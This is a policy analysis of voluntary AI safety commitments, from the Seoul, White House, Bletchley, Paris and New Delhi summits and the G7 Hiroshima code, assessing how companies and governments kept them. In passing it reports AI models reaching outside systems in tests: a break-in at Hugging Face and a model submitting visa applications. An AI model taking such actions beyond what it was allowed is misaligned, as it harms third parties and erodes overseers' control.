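The commitments named nobody to check whether the companies had published anything, so non-profits did. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded each company's published policy against the components of the pledge in its Seoul Commitment Tracker, released just after the 10 February deadline. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, summarises the grades as six firms complying fully, four complying partly and six falling short.

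A company could comply fully and still have a weak framework. The Midas Project's best grade was a B-, for Anthropic, and it gave six companies an F. It found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. This matters because a company that promises to act when a model gives "significant" help to an attacker, without defining "significant", can decide whether the help was significant after seeing the test results. The grades are one advocacy group's judgment, and another reviewer might have graded differently. It is easier to verify whether a company published a framework at all.

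In March 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed frameworks from twelve companies in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Ten of the companies were among the original 16 signatories, although xAI's framework was only a draft. Of the other six signatories, Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published none. IBM had summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR's list is consistent with the Midas Project's count, which judged four of the ten signatories' frameworks incomplete.

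### What happened to the promise to stop

Promises to hold back a finished model have lasted less well than promises to publish a safety framework. Publishing a framework takes some staff time, while holding back a model can mean losing a product and a place in the market. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 2026), reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". The institute campaigns against a race to build superintelligence, so it is not a neutral judge, but its criticism extended to Anthropic, which ranked first in the same review with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C.

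In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to say so publicly if it did. A company that stops alone loses customers without making the world much safer, but every signatory could have made that argument in May 2024, and the Seoul promise contains no exception for what competitors do. OpenAI can correctly answer that the signatories had allowed their approaches to evolve, but that provision left companies a lot of room to weaken their commitments.

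In late September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Associated Press). The Seoul signatories had promised to make this kind of decision. But the halt came more than two years after they made that promise, and after OpenAI's models had hacked outside systems. The company also had plenty of reasons for caution unrelated to Seoul.

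### Which promises became law

California law now requires some of what the companies promised in Seoul. Governor Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework much like the one in the Seoul pledge, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million. The act does not set the risk thresholds, and a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

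The European Union went further on the duty to stop developing models that are too risky. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. The accompanying code of practice, which independent experts drafted with the companies and others, describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to continue developing or selling a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but the act's duties are binding, and from August 2026 the act lets the European Commission fine companies that breach them. Mistral signed the code, although it had missed the Paris deadline for publishing a framework. Meta had published its framework in time but refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

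Calling these laws results of the Seoul summit would give it too much credit. The European Parliament had passed the AI Act two months earlier, and in February 2024 a Californian senator had introduced a stricter bill, which Newsom later vetoed. The pledges may have made the second Californian bill easier to pass, because a company finds it hard to argue that a rule is unworkable when it has promised a head of government to do the same thing. The bill's sponsors could also point out that major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, and that not all of them did so adequately.

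The difference in legal form also matters in court. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that lawyers suing OpenAI over its models' break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, invoked the Californian act. They could not have sued for breach of the Seoul commitments, because a voluntary promise to two foreign governments gives a hacking victim no rights.

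### The White House pledges of 2023

In July 2023, ten months before the Seoul summit, President Biden announced a similar set of eight voluntary commitments from seven companies. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models before release by attacking them (red-teaming), to share information about risks, to help users recognise AI-generated content and to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards.

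Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. The pledges did not define success, so the researchers used the pledges' own words to break them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, they split the promise on societal risks into four: whether a company empowers its safety teams, advances safety research, takes steps on privacy and protects children. They then searched each company's own publications, scoring an indicator one if the documents showed that the company had done what it described, and zero otherwise.

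The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of the 30 indicators). Apple scored lowest, at 13%, partly because it had signed less than six months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its word. Wang and colleagues used only what companies disclosed, and a sensible security team doesn't publish all its defences. Some of the eleven, such as Salesforce and Palantir, are mainly known for other products and may have had few valuable weights to protect. The 53% therefore measures how much of the pledges the public could confirm. Scores can also be too high, since a company can earn a point for something it was doing before it signed.

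The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which are also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work. All six were in the first group to sign. They also had the largest safety teams and the most to disclose, so their scores are hard to attribute to the president's attention alone. Inflection, the seventh company in that group, also pledged before the president, but it scored zero on weight security and later missed the Paris deadline. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, which probably affected those results more than any summit did.

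Wang and colleagues blame the design of the pledges. The White House created no way of monitoring them and did not ask companies to report on progress. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify what counts as completion, apply to the companies for which they make sense, and include a public report after a set period, such as six months.

### A "morally binding" accord in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 29 September, after a lunch at the White House, President Trump signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with six technology executives. They were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg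 Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The White House also calls the commitment the Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the pledges of 2023 and 2024, did not sign.

The companies promised four "layers of controls and audits", which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in detail:

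1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. These cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team to make sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from all of them and see that the company acts.

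This is a plan for supervision, and little in it is specific to AI. It leaves out the boldest parts of the Seoul commitments. None of the four layers includes a threshold, a promise to hold back a dangerous model or a duty to publish what the auditor finds. The external auditor does go further than Seoul, where the companies agreed only to consider outside evaluations and to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all".

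Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding", a phrase with no legal meaning, and Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Zuckerberg and Amodei called the accord a start. The signatories accept in the text that it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but Trump opposes federal legislation on AI and Congress is deadlocked. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society told the Associated Press that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

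The pledge could acquire legal force through the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, which can act against companies that mislead customers. A company that publicly promises an independent audit and never has one might be misleading them. On 4 October Trump named the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as one of the heads of a new task force on AI (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The commission would still have to show that the broken promise was likely to mislead consumers, and the administration, which praises "self-policing", may not want it to try.

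The task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, started quickly under its chair, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the task force's first "action" followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. By mid-October it had adopted a charter and told companies to report such incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

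The accord had no deadlines. Clayton's task force and the six companies added them at a meeting on 3 December, which Trump is not reported to have attended. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and it will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

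| Test | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Voluntary pledge | Voluntary pledge; parts later became law in California and the EU | Voluntary pledge, "morally binding" |
| Precision | Eight broad promises, no deadlines | A published framework by the Paris summit | Four layers of control; officials added dates in December |
| Checking | None | None official; two non-profits kept lists | An auditor whom each company hires; a board committee |
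| Delivery | Public evidence for 53% of indicators on average | Ten of 16 published a framework by March 2025; several later weakened pledges to pause | First deadlines fall on 31 December 2026 |

### Did the audience or the deadline matter?

Supporters of such pledges argue that companies act when a president or prime minister is watching and a deadline is approaching. Sceptics reply that companies promise what they already planned to do. Both arguments have some merit, and the Seoul commitments allow a rough test of them because only some signatories already had a safety framework.

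Three of the sixteen companies had already published safety frameworks before the Seoul summit. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December, and Google four days before the summit. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) described a common view at the time that these three had safety plans and other companies did not. The pledge to publish added very little for them. Of the thirteen companies that started without one, seven had published a framework by March 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in the first ten days of February, on or just before the deadline.

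The pledge's deadline appears to have brought the work forward. Four of the companies finished in the same ten days, six months before the European AI Act's rules for their models took effect that August. The companies would soon have needed such a document for the Act anyway, which probably explains why some of them were willing to write one, but not why they finished so early. For companies that sold little in Europe, the pledge's deadline may be why they wrote one at all.

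The evidence for the leaders' influence is weaker. By February 2025 Sunak had lost office and the National Assembly had suspended Yoon, so neither of the leaders who had presided over the session was in a position to object if companies missed the deadline. Companies that published on time were more likely thinking of the next summit, the press and the non-profits tracking who had published. Leaders may still have helped to get the pledges signed, since a chief executive will probably sign something for a president that the company's lawyers would have rejected from an official. No one has a comparison that could show this. Six of the 16 companies that signed in Seoul missed the deadline without any penalty.

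In Washington, the president hosted the event and officials set the dates two months later. The sceptics have a better case there because, as Rugaber and colleagues note, the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had previously promised them. OpenAI's board, for example, has had a safety committee since 2024. The six companies are also among the richest in the world and can hire an auditor in four weeks if they want to. They will write the contracts that determine what the auditor may examine and whether anyone outside the company will read the findings.

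## Bletchley Park, Paris and New Delhi: AI summits that leaders attended in person

Of the in-person summits, Bletchley Park in November 2023 is the closest match to Seoul because the texts from both leaders' sessions list the same ten countries and the European Union. Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026 were much larger and had broader agendas.

### Bletchley Park, first day: the declaration

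In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Rishi Sunak and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on AI. Sunak announced one in June, which gave officials about five months to organise it. According to Ritchie and colleagues, some Conservatives opposed inviting China, but Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean far less, and a Chinese delegation came.

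On 1 November, the first day of the Bletchley Park summit, 28 countries and the EU agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. Velasco and colleagues note that this day was held at ministerial level, so the best-known text of the AI summits came from a meeting of ministers, not leaders.

The signatories accepted that frontier AI had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not, and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. This shared description of the danger was the declaration's main achievement, since both the United States and China signed it. The promises were weaker. In the text published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments "resolve" to intensify their cooperation and to support a network of scientific research on frontier AI safety. They also plan to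 build "respective risk-based policies", while "recognising our approaches may differ", which lets each government keep to its own plans. The only date is in the last sentence, where they look forward to meeting again in 2024.

At Bletchley Park, governments promised to meet again and to produce an expert report on AI risks. These were modest promises, but governments kept them. They met in Seoul, and Yoshua Bengio's panel wrote the report, which gave later meetings a common account of the science.

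### Bletchley Park, second day: the testing statement

The leaders' session on 2 November dealt with a narrower problem, the testing of frontier models. Shortly before the summit, Sunak had pointed out that only the companies that built these models were testing them. "We should not rely on them marking their own homework," he said. Ten AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, joined the eleven governments for the session, but China did not take part.

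The session ended with a chair's statement, in which the host reports what the participants agreed. This is weaker than a declaration because nobody else formally adopts the wording, but the content was more specific than the previous day's. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments recognised their "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" on frontier models. The tests should cover dangers to national security and the public, and take place before and after a model's release.

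Most of the promises were qualified in ways that let governments avoid acting on them. Governments "plan, depending on their circumstances" to invest in their own testing capacity. They "will plan to" work together and share results with countries where a model will be used, provided they can do so "safely, securely and appropriately". They would develop shared standards "in due course".

The statement also divided responsibilities between governments, which mattered a great deal later. If a company develops a model in the United States and is about to release it in Britain, the US government is responsible for ensuring that someone outside the company tests it. Britain remains responsible for protecting its own citizens, and may receive the test results if the US government thinks it appropriate to share them. Because most leading developers are American, most of the promise depended on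 the US government.

The companies "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests but did not promise in the statement to hand over any model before release. In its press release, the UK government described the outcome as a move away from leaving responsibility for safety "solely with the companies". That was the intent, but the companies still decided who saw their models.

Britain had just turned its AI taskforce into the world's first AI safety institute, and one clause set a precise first milestone for the institute, which was to have its evaluation process ready in time for the next generation of models, including those due out in 2024. The institute seems to have met that milestone. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in 2024 that his company gave the institute access to a model when it was time for tests and that the institute's staff were "just instantly running large-scale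 tests". Clark was speaking only for Anthropic, which had chosen to cooperate, so his account doesn't show how many other models the institute tested before release.

The United States moved more slowly. Its institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that the institute added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI only in May 2026, two and a half years after all three attended the Bletchley session. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order rules out compulsory licensing and does not directly mention testing. It puts the Treasury and the security agencies in charge, and Tanner and colleagues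 could not tell whether the scheme would connect with the institute's evaluations.

Governments now test some models before release, which they barely did in 2023, but an American developer can still refuse. The nearest thing to a binding rule was not a summit agreement but an executive order that President Biden issued to coincide with the Bletchley summit. It required developers of the most powerful systems to report their training runs and safety tests to the American government. Because the order's legal force came from American law, a new president could revoke it alone, and President Trump did so in January 2025.

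### Paris: a broader agenda and two refusals

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with participants from more than 100 countries. The French organisers invited far more governments than Britain had.

The resulting statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) has six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthiness, innovation without market concentration, the future of work, environmental sustainability and international governance. The signatories announced a platform and incubator for "public interest AI", an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on jobs. They gave no budgets or dates for these projects.

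The Paris statement covers safety in one short paragraph. In it, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note" the voluntary commitments made there, and say they will keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity". The word "risk" appears nowhere else in the statement, while the Bletchley Declaration uses it more than a dozen times. The statement does not mention catastrophic harm or the thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to discuss in Paris.

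Leaders played no part in the final wording. The Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all the member states' delegations had approved the text by 7.09 pm on 6 February, four days before the summit opened. The notice calls the text an "NBI" (non-binding instrument), so the EU, at least, regarded it as non-binding. Italy approved the text but reserved its decision on joining the public-interest platform, because there were "not enough details about it available to date".

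Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed the statement, as did the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. The American reasons have to be inferred mainly from Vice President Vance's speech in Paris, where he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The statement also endorsed several things the new administration disliked, including a larger role for the United Nations in governing AI and attention to gender equality. A British government spokesperson complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. That is a reasonable description of the text, but Britain also had good reason to stay close to Washington that month, so its stated objection may not have been the whole explanation.

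The Paris signatories got one clear result, though the summit was supporting a process already under way. They reaffirmed a commitment, made in the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024, to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel at the United Nations. The General Assembly set up both, and the panel presented its first report when the dialogue opened in Geneva in July 2026, with all 193 member states invited.

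### New Delhi: nearly everyone signs

By the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the subject of the series had become what the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the "real-world impact of AI". Delegates came from more than 100 countries and included over 20 heads of state, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. The United States and China, which have the strongest AI companies, sent less senior officials. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, led the American delegation, and a vice-minister of science led the Chinese one.

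The New Delhi Declaration has seven themes, which the Indian hosts called chakras, and under most of them the signatories "take note" of something that India or its partners had prepared. These include a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses for other countries to copy, a network of scientific institutions and a playbook on training workers. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published on the website of the Embassy of India in Belgrade, uses the word "voluntary" ten times and "non-binding" three times, but never uses "safety" or "risk". The section closest to safety, "Secure and Trusted AI", recognises the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures".

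The embassy lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers of the declaration, including the United States, Britain, China, Russia, Iran and Israel. Later totals are slightly higher, probably because more governments joined after the summit. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) counts 89 countries and the EU, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91 countries and organisations. The two governments that had refused to sign in Paris had little left to object to, because the text contains nothing on human rights, gender equality or the United Nations and does not call on anyone to act.

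The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a draft dated 10 February, nine days before the leaders adopted the declaration. The adopted text differs from the draft only in the list of endorsers, the number of countries, which the draft left blank, and corrections of spelling, grammar and punctuation.

Companies also signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and four Indian developers, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*. They agreed to share anonymised information about how people use AI and to improve the testing of models in different languages and cultural settings. IAPS calls this a retreat from the Seoul pledges, and on severe risks it plainly was. But the pledge on languages has some value for safety, for the same reason that the safety institutes ran joint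 tests in several languages. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, regard it as a clear but non-binding requirement and credit years of research and advocacy for it.

The leaders' presence was more useful for announcements. The Indian government reported more than $250 billion in infrastructure investment pledges. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, offered to host the next summit in Geneva during a working session with other leaders. Swissinfo reports that the United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit. The Emirates will also co-chair the Geneva summit, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit* (2026).

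| Test | Bletchley Declaration | Bletchley testing statement | Paris statement | New Delhi Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Political commitment | Chair's report of a political commitment | Political commitment; "NBI" in EU records | Political commitment, repeatedly labelled voluntary |
| Precision | A meeting in 2024; otherwise broad aims | British tests ready for the models of 2024; other promises hedged | New platform and observatories, with no dates or sums | Almost none |
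| Checking | None | None | A list of later events for "follow up"; nobody in charge | None |
| Delivery | Seoul summit and a scientific report | Testing began in Britain and the United States, with voluntary access | UN dialogue and panel met in 2026, under an earlier UN promise | Very little to deliver |

### Did attendance change the texts?

The same eleven governments took part in a leaders' session at Bletchley, held in person, and another in Seoul, held by video. The Bletchley session produced the testing statement, which specifies when tests should happen and which government is responsible, while the Seoul session produced a declaration with almost no actions in it. Differences other than the format may explain this. The Bletchley text was only a chair's statement, so participants had less reason to fight over the wording, and Britain had a new institute to promote. The Seoul hosts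 had also deliberately left practical matters to the ministers' meeting the next day. Paris and New Delhi are stronger evidence against the idea that meeting in person makes leaders' texts firmer, because leaders went there in large numbers and adopted vaguer texts, which officials had completed days earlier.

The growing number of signatories may help explain the change in agenda. It rose from 29 at Bletchley to 60 in Paris and 89 in New Delhi, while references to risk in the texts they signed fell to one and then to none. The more than 1,500 written submissions that organisers collected before the 2026 UN dialogue offer some evidence of why a larger group would want a different agenda. Governments put building up countries' capacity first, whereas most other groups put safety first. A government with no frontier developer and few data centres has an interest in getting access to AI, but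 little say over how a laboratory in San Francisco tests its models.

Seoul doesn't fit this pattern, because its 28 ministerial participants agreed on more specifics than the eleven in the leaders' session. France and India also chose the subject and the guest list together. They wanted a summit about access, jobs and investment, and invited governments that cared about those things, so it would be unfair to blame the guests for the agenda.

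Inviting fewer countries would not have brought back the Bletchley language by 2026 either. Any small group of leading AI countries would have included the United States, whose delegation in New Delhi explicitly rejected global governance of AI. Wider attendance probably pushed safety down the agenda, but after the change of government in Washington, even the original eleven could have agreed on little.

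### The Oxford proposals

Velasco and colleagues foresaw some of this in a January 2025 memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, warning that the series could lose political attention and drift from its subject. They credited the leaders' involvement with driving governments to act and strengthening the safety teams inside AI companies. One of the lead authors, Henry de Zoete, had run the British government's work on Bletchley, so this assessment is partly an organiser's view of his own summit.

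Their main proposal was to split the summit into two tracks. Track 1 would cover only the governance of advanced AI. Its possible members were the EU and fifteen countries, including China, India and the United Arab Emirates. Leading companies could take part as members or observers. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and would cover public-interest uses of AI. The host could shape Track 2 as it liked, but a committee of Track 1 members would maintain a multi-year plan. Countries would bid to host two years in advance, and the previous, current and next hosts would work together.

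They wanted a small core staff that would stay on from one summit to the next and work alongside people from the host government, in addition to the technical and ministerial meetings between summits. If these had existed in 2024, the Seoul ministers' promise on risk thresholds might have turned out differently. The staff would have tracked the promise, participants at an autumn meeting could have compared drafts, and the French hosts would have had to put the results on the agenda or explain why not. Somebody would have noticed that no proposals were coming, although the scientific problem would have remained unsolved.

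In July 2026, Velasco and colleagues welcomed the summits' growing attendance and the naming of hosts through 2028, but found that informal structures, agendas set by each host and an improvised secretariat still limited the series' effect on policy. They again called for the two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings. The recent arrangements go some way towards shared hosting, since the Emirates will have had two years' notice and a turn as co-chair, much as Britain helped to run Seoul and India helped to run Paris.

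The gaps between summits have been growing. Seoul came six months after Bletchley, Paris nine months after Seoul, and New Delhi a year after Paris. Geneva is due sixteen months after New Delhi. After Paris, de Zoete argued in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Spring Newsletter* that even a year was too long, since companies were releasing new models every quarter, and asked for summits every six months. Few presidents will fly to two AI summits a year, but a short online session could keep leaders involved between the larger meetings. That is a better argument for video than any in the Seoul texts.

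### The case for leaving it to the hosts

A supporter of the present arrangement could cite Bletchley. Sunak chose the subject, invited China for one day and a smaller group for the next, and had the summit ready in five months. A standing committee might have needed that long to agree on its own membership. Velasco and colleagues concede that flexibility helped win governments over at the start, that a host works harder for a summit it can shape, and that fixed rules might keep some countries away. They also think political will matters more than any particular design.

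The argument has become stronger since it was first made. A Track 1 committee in 2026 would have had to include the United States and China. If it worked by consensus, either country could have kept frontier risks off the agenda of every summit for years, whereas under the present system a willing host can bring them back. Formal status doesn't guarantee that a forum will last, either. The UN dialogue is backed by a General Assembly resolution, but its current mandate covers only one more session, in 2027.

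The reply doesn't resolve the problem of forgotten promises. A host that can choose its subject can also forget what was promised at the last summit, as happened with the thresholds in Paris. A few permanent staff could publish a list of promises and what became of them, without needing a veto-prone committee above them or taking anything away from the host. This is the least ambitious of the Oxford proposals and the easiest to defend, though a government that had quietly dropped a promise might prefer not to pay for the list.

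Switzerland is planning the Geneva summit largely on the model of the earlier ones. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the dates as 21 and 22 June 2027 and the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The government has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of positioning the summit and finding support for its possible results. Preparatory events will be open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The Swiss describe these events as a way to start discussions and have not announced a review of what governments promised at the previous four summits.

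## The G7's Hiroshima AI Process: ministers and leaders in turn

In 2023, a year before the Seoul summit, the G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process, in which leaders and digital ministers took turns working on AI, largely by video. Its main product was a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Four successive G7 presidencies have worked on the code.

### From a summit in May to a video call in December

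The leaders met in person in Hiroshima in May 2023 and agreed to set up a ministerial forum on generative AI (systems, such as chatbots, that produce new text or images), according to Computing's *G7 leaders advocate for global AI standards*. They asked for discussions, not a code of conduct. The digital ministers had already discussed governing AI at the end of April, so the leaders were naming existing work and giving it higher priority.

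Over the summer the OECD compiled a report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI, and on 7 September the ministers met by video. In a statement released that day (G7, 2023), they promised to write guiding principles and a code of conduct "to be presented to leaders for discussion", and listed ten principles for developers that might go into them. They also aimed to finish a wider policy framework by the end of the year.

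The leaders' next step was only a written statement, published on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit opened (G7, 2023). It mentions no meeting. The leaders welcomed the finished principles and code and instructed ministers to complete the framework by the end of the year, a deadline the ministers had set themselves in September. Their only new request was a work plan for continuing the process.

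The ministers met by video again on 1 December for two and a quarter hours, according to *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers’ Meeting* (2023) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. They spent part of the meeting on international data flows. They adopted the framework and the work plan, and five days later the leaders took them up in a video session chaired by Prime Minister Kishida.

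The leaders' session lasted about an hour and a half, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023). President Zelenskyy of Ukraine joined at the start, and the agenda also included the Middle East, climate change and economic security. The ministry's account includes shared conclusions on Ukraine and the Middle East but only Kishida's own remarks on AI, so the leaders may not have discussed AI much.

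| Date in 2023 | Who acted | Format | What they did about the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Leaders | Summit in person | Ordered ministerial discussions on generative AI |
| 7 September | Ministers | Video meeting | Promised a code and listed ten possible principles |
| 30 October | Leaders | Written statement | Welcomed the finished code; asked for a work plan |
| 1 December | Ministers | Video meeting | Put the code in a framework; promised monitoring tools |
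| 6 December | Leaders | Video meeting | Endorsed what the ministers had adopted |

### What the leaders changed in the code

The code gives developers recommendations under eleven headings, which match the eleven guiding principles. Officials working for the digital ministers produced both documents. They edited the principles between September, when there were ten, and October, when there were eleven.

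Some of the edits made the text firmer. In September developers were to "endeavor to identify and mitigate vulnerabilities" after releasing a model, and in October the officials dropped "endeavor". Developers were now also to implement their risk policies as well as write them, and to reduce risks throughout a system's life instead of only before its release. Other edits gave companies more discretion. They were to use watermarks and similar marks on AI-generated content only "where technically feasible", and to adopt international standards only "where appropriate". The eleventh principle, on protecting personal data and intellectual property, was new, although the ministers had said in September that they were still considering the subject.

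These look like the results of ordinary negotiation between officials. The leaders only welcomed the outcome. They did not meet in October, so they had no occasion to negotiate it together.

The leaders met in December but added even less. The AI paragraph of their 6 December statement (G7, 2023) reuses several of the ministers' sentences from five days earlier. The ministers had written that the framework "shows that democracies can act quickly", and the leaders wrote that the process "shows that we can act quickly". The one change that could matter to a company was a softer verb. In October the leaders had called on developers to "commit to the application" of the code, while in December they called on "AI actors" to "support" it. The ministers' text was in practice already final, although Asia News Network's *G7 agrees on AI-related guidelines at ministerial meeting* had reported before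 the leaders' session that the G7 would reach a final agreement there.

The leaders have a better claim to credit for the work plan, which they asked for and the ministers delivered within five weeks. In the plan, published on 1 December, the ministers promised to propose "monitoring tools and mechanisms" to help companies stay accountable for following the code (G7, 2023). This promise led to the only checks on whether companies follow it. Officials may have suggested the plan to the leaders, since sherpas also draft leaders' statements, but a ministry finds it harder to put off an instruction from seven heads of government than a task it set itself.

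It is difficult to judge whether the ministers would have finished the code in 2023 without the leaders. They had to reconcile the EU, which was negotiating a binding law, with governments that preferred voluntary rules, and the leaders' order gave all of them a reason to settle. But even without that order, Japan would have wanted a result bearing Hiroshima's name before its presidency ended on 31 December.

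### How the reporting framework works

The code is not binding. The G7 governments did not promise to enforce it, and the companies did not sign it. Its eleven principles also contain no numbers, thresholds or dates. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase*, which covers a later trial with companies, describes the code as "high-level principles rather than specific requirements". For example, companies can decide for themselves what counts as "robust" under the instruction to "invest in and implement robust security controls".

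The G7 took fourteen months to turn its monitoring promise into a working framework, with ministers and leaders again acting in turn. G7 digital ministers adopted the Trento Declaration in March 2024, and in line with it their working group asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring the code. The leaders then reaffirmed the plan for a reporting framework in their Apulia summit communiqué, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). After a pilot, the OECD launched the framework on 7 February 2025.

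An organisation that wants to take part fills in a questionnaire. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the questionnaire covers risk identification, information security, transparency, governance, content authentication, safety research and the advancement of human and global interests. The OECD publishes the answers in full under the organisation's name and invites it to update them every year.

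The OECD "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" the answers before publication, according to the disclaimer on the OECD page that lists the reports, and a listing does not certify that an organisation follows the code. If a developer writes that it hires outside experts to attack every new model before release, readers learn only that it was willing to say so publicly. They don't learn whether the experts came, how long they had or what they found, because nobody asks for the contract or the test results. The OECD also forbids organisations to include confidential information, which rules out much of the detail an outsider would need to verify a claim about security.

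Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed reports under the framework by April 2025. The framework could not have detected the intrusions into outside systems that the two companies disclosed in 2026, because it collects descriptions of companies' practices, not evidence of how well those practices work.

There is still a case for unverified reports. Developers all answer the same questions, so a customer or regulator can compare two of them and notice what one leaves out. A company that publicly describes a practice also risks a former employee later showing that it never existed. Verification would require expert staff and access to the models, and fewer companies would volunteer for it. Participants in the trial were already worried about the confidentiality of their submissions.

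### Who reports

The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first 19 reports, published in April 2025. Organisations eventually submitted 25 reports under the first version of the questionnaire. On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a second version, which is simpler for small firms, has separate questions for those who build models and those who only use them, and covers AI agents. The OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to report under it.

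By the end of November 2026, 35 organisations had reports under the new version. They included fewer than half of those that had pledged. Amazon and SoftBank, which had reported in 2025, were missing from the new list, as was Mistral. Meta and xAI had neither pledged nor reported.

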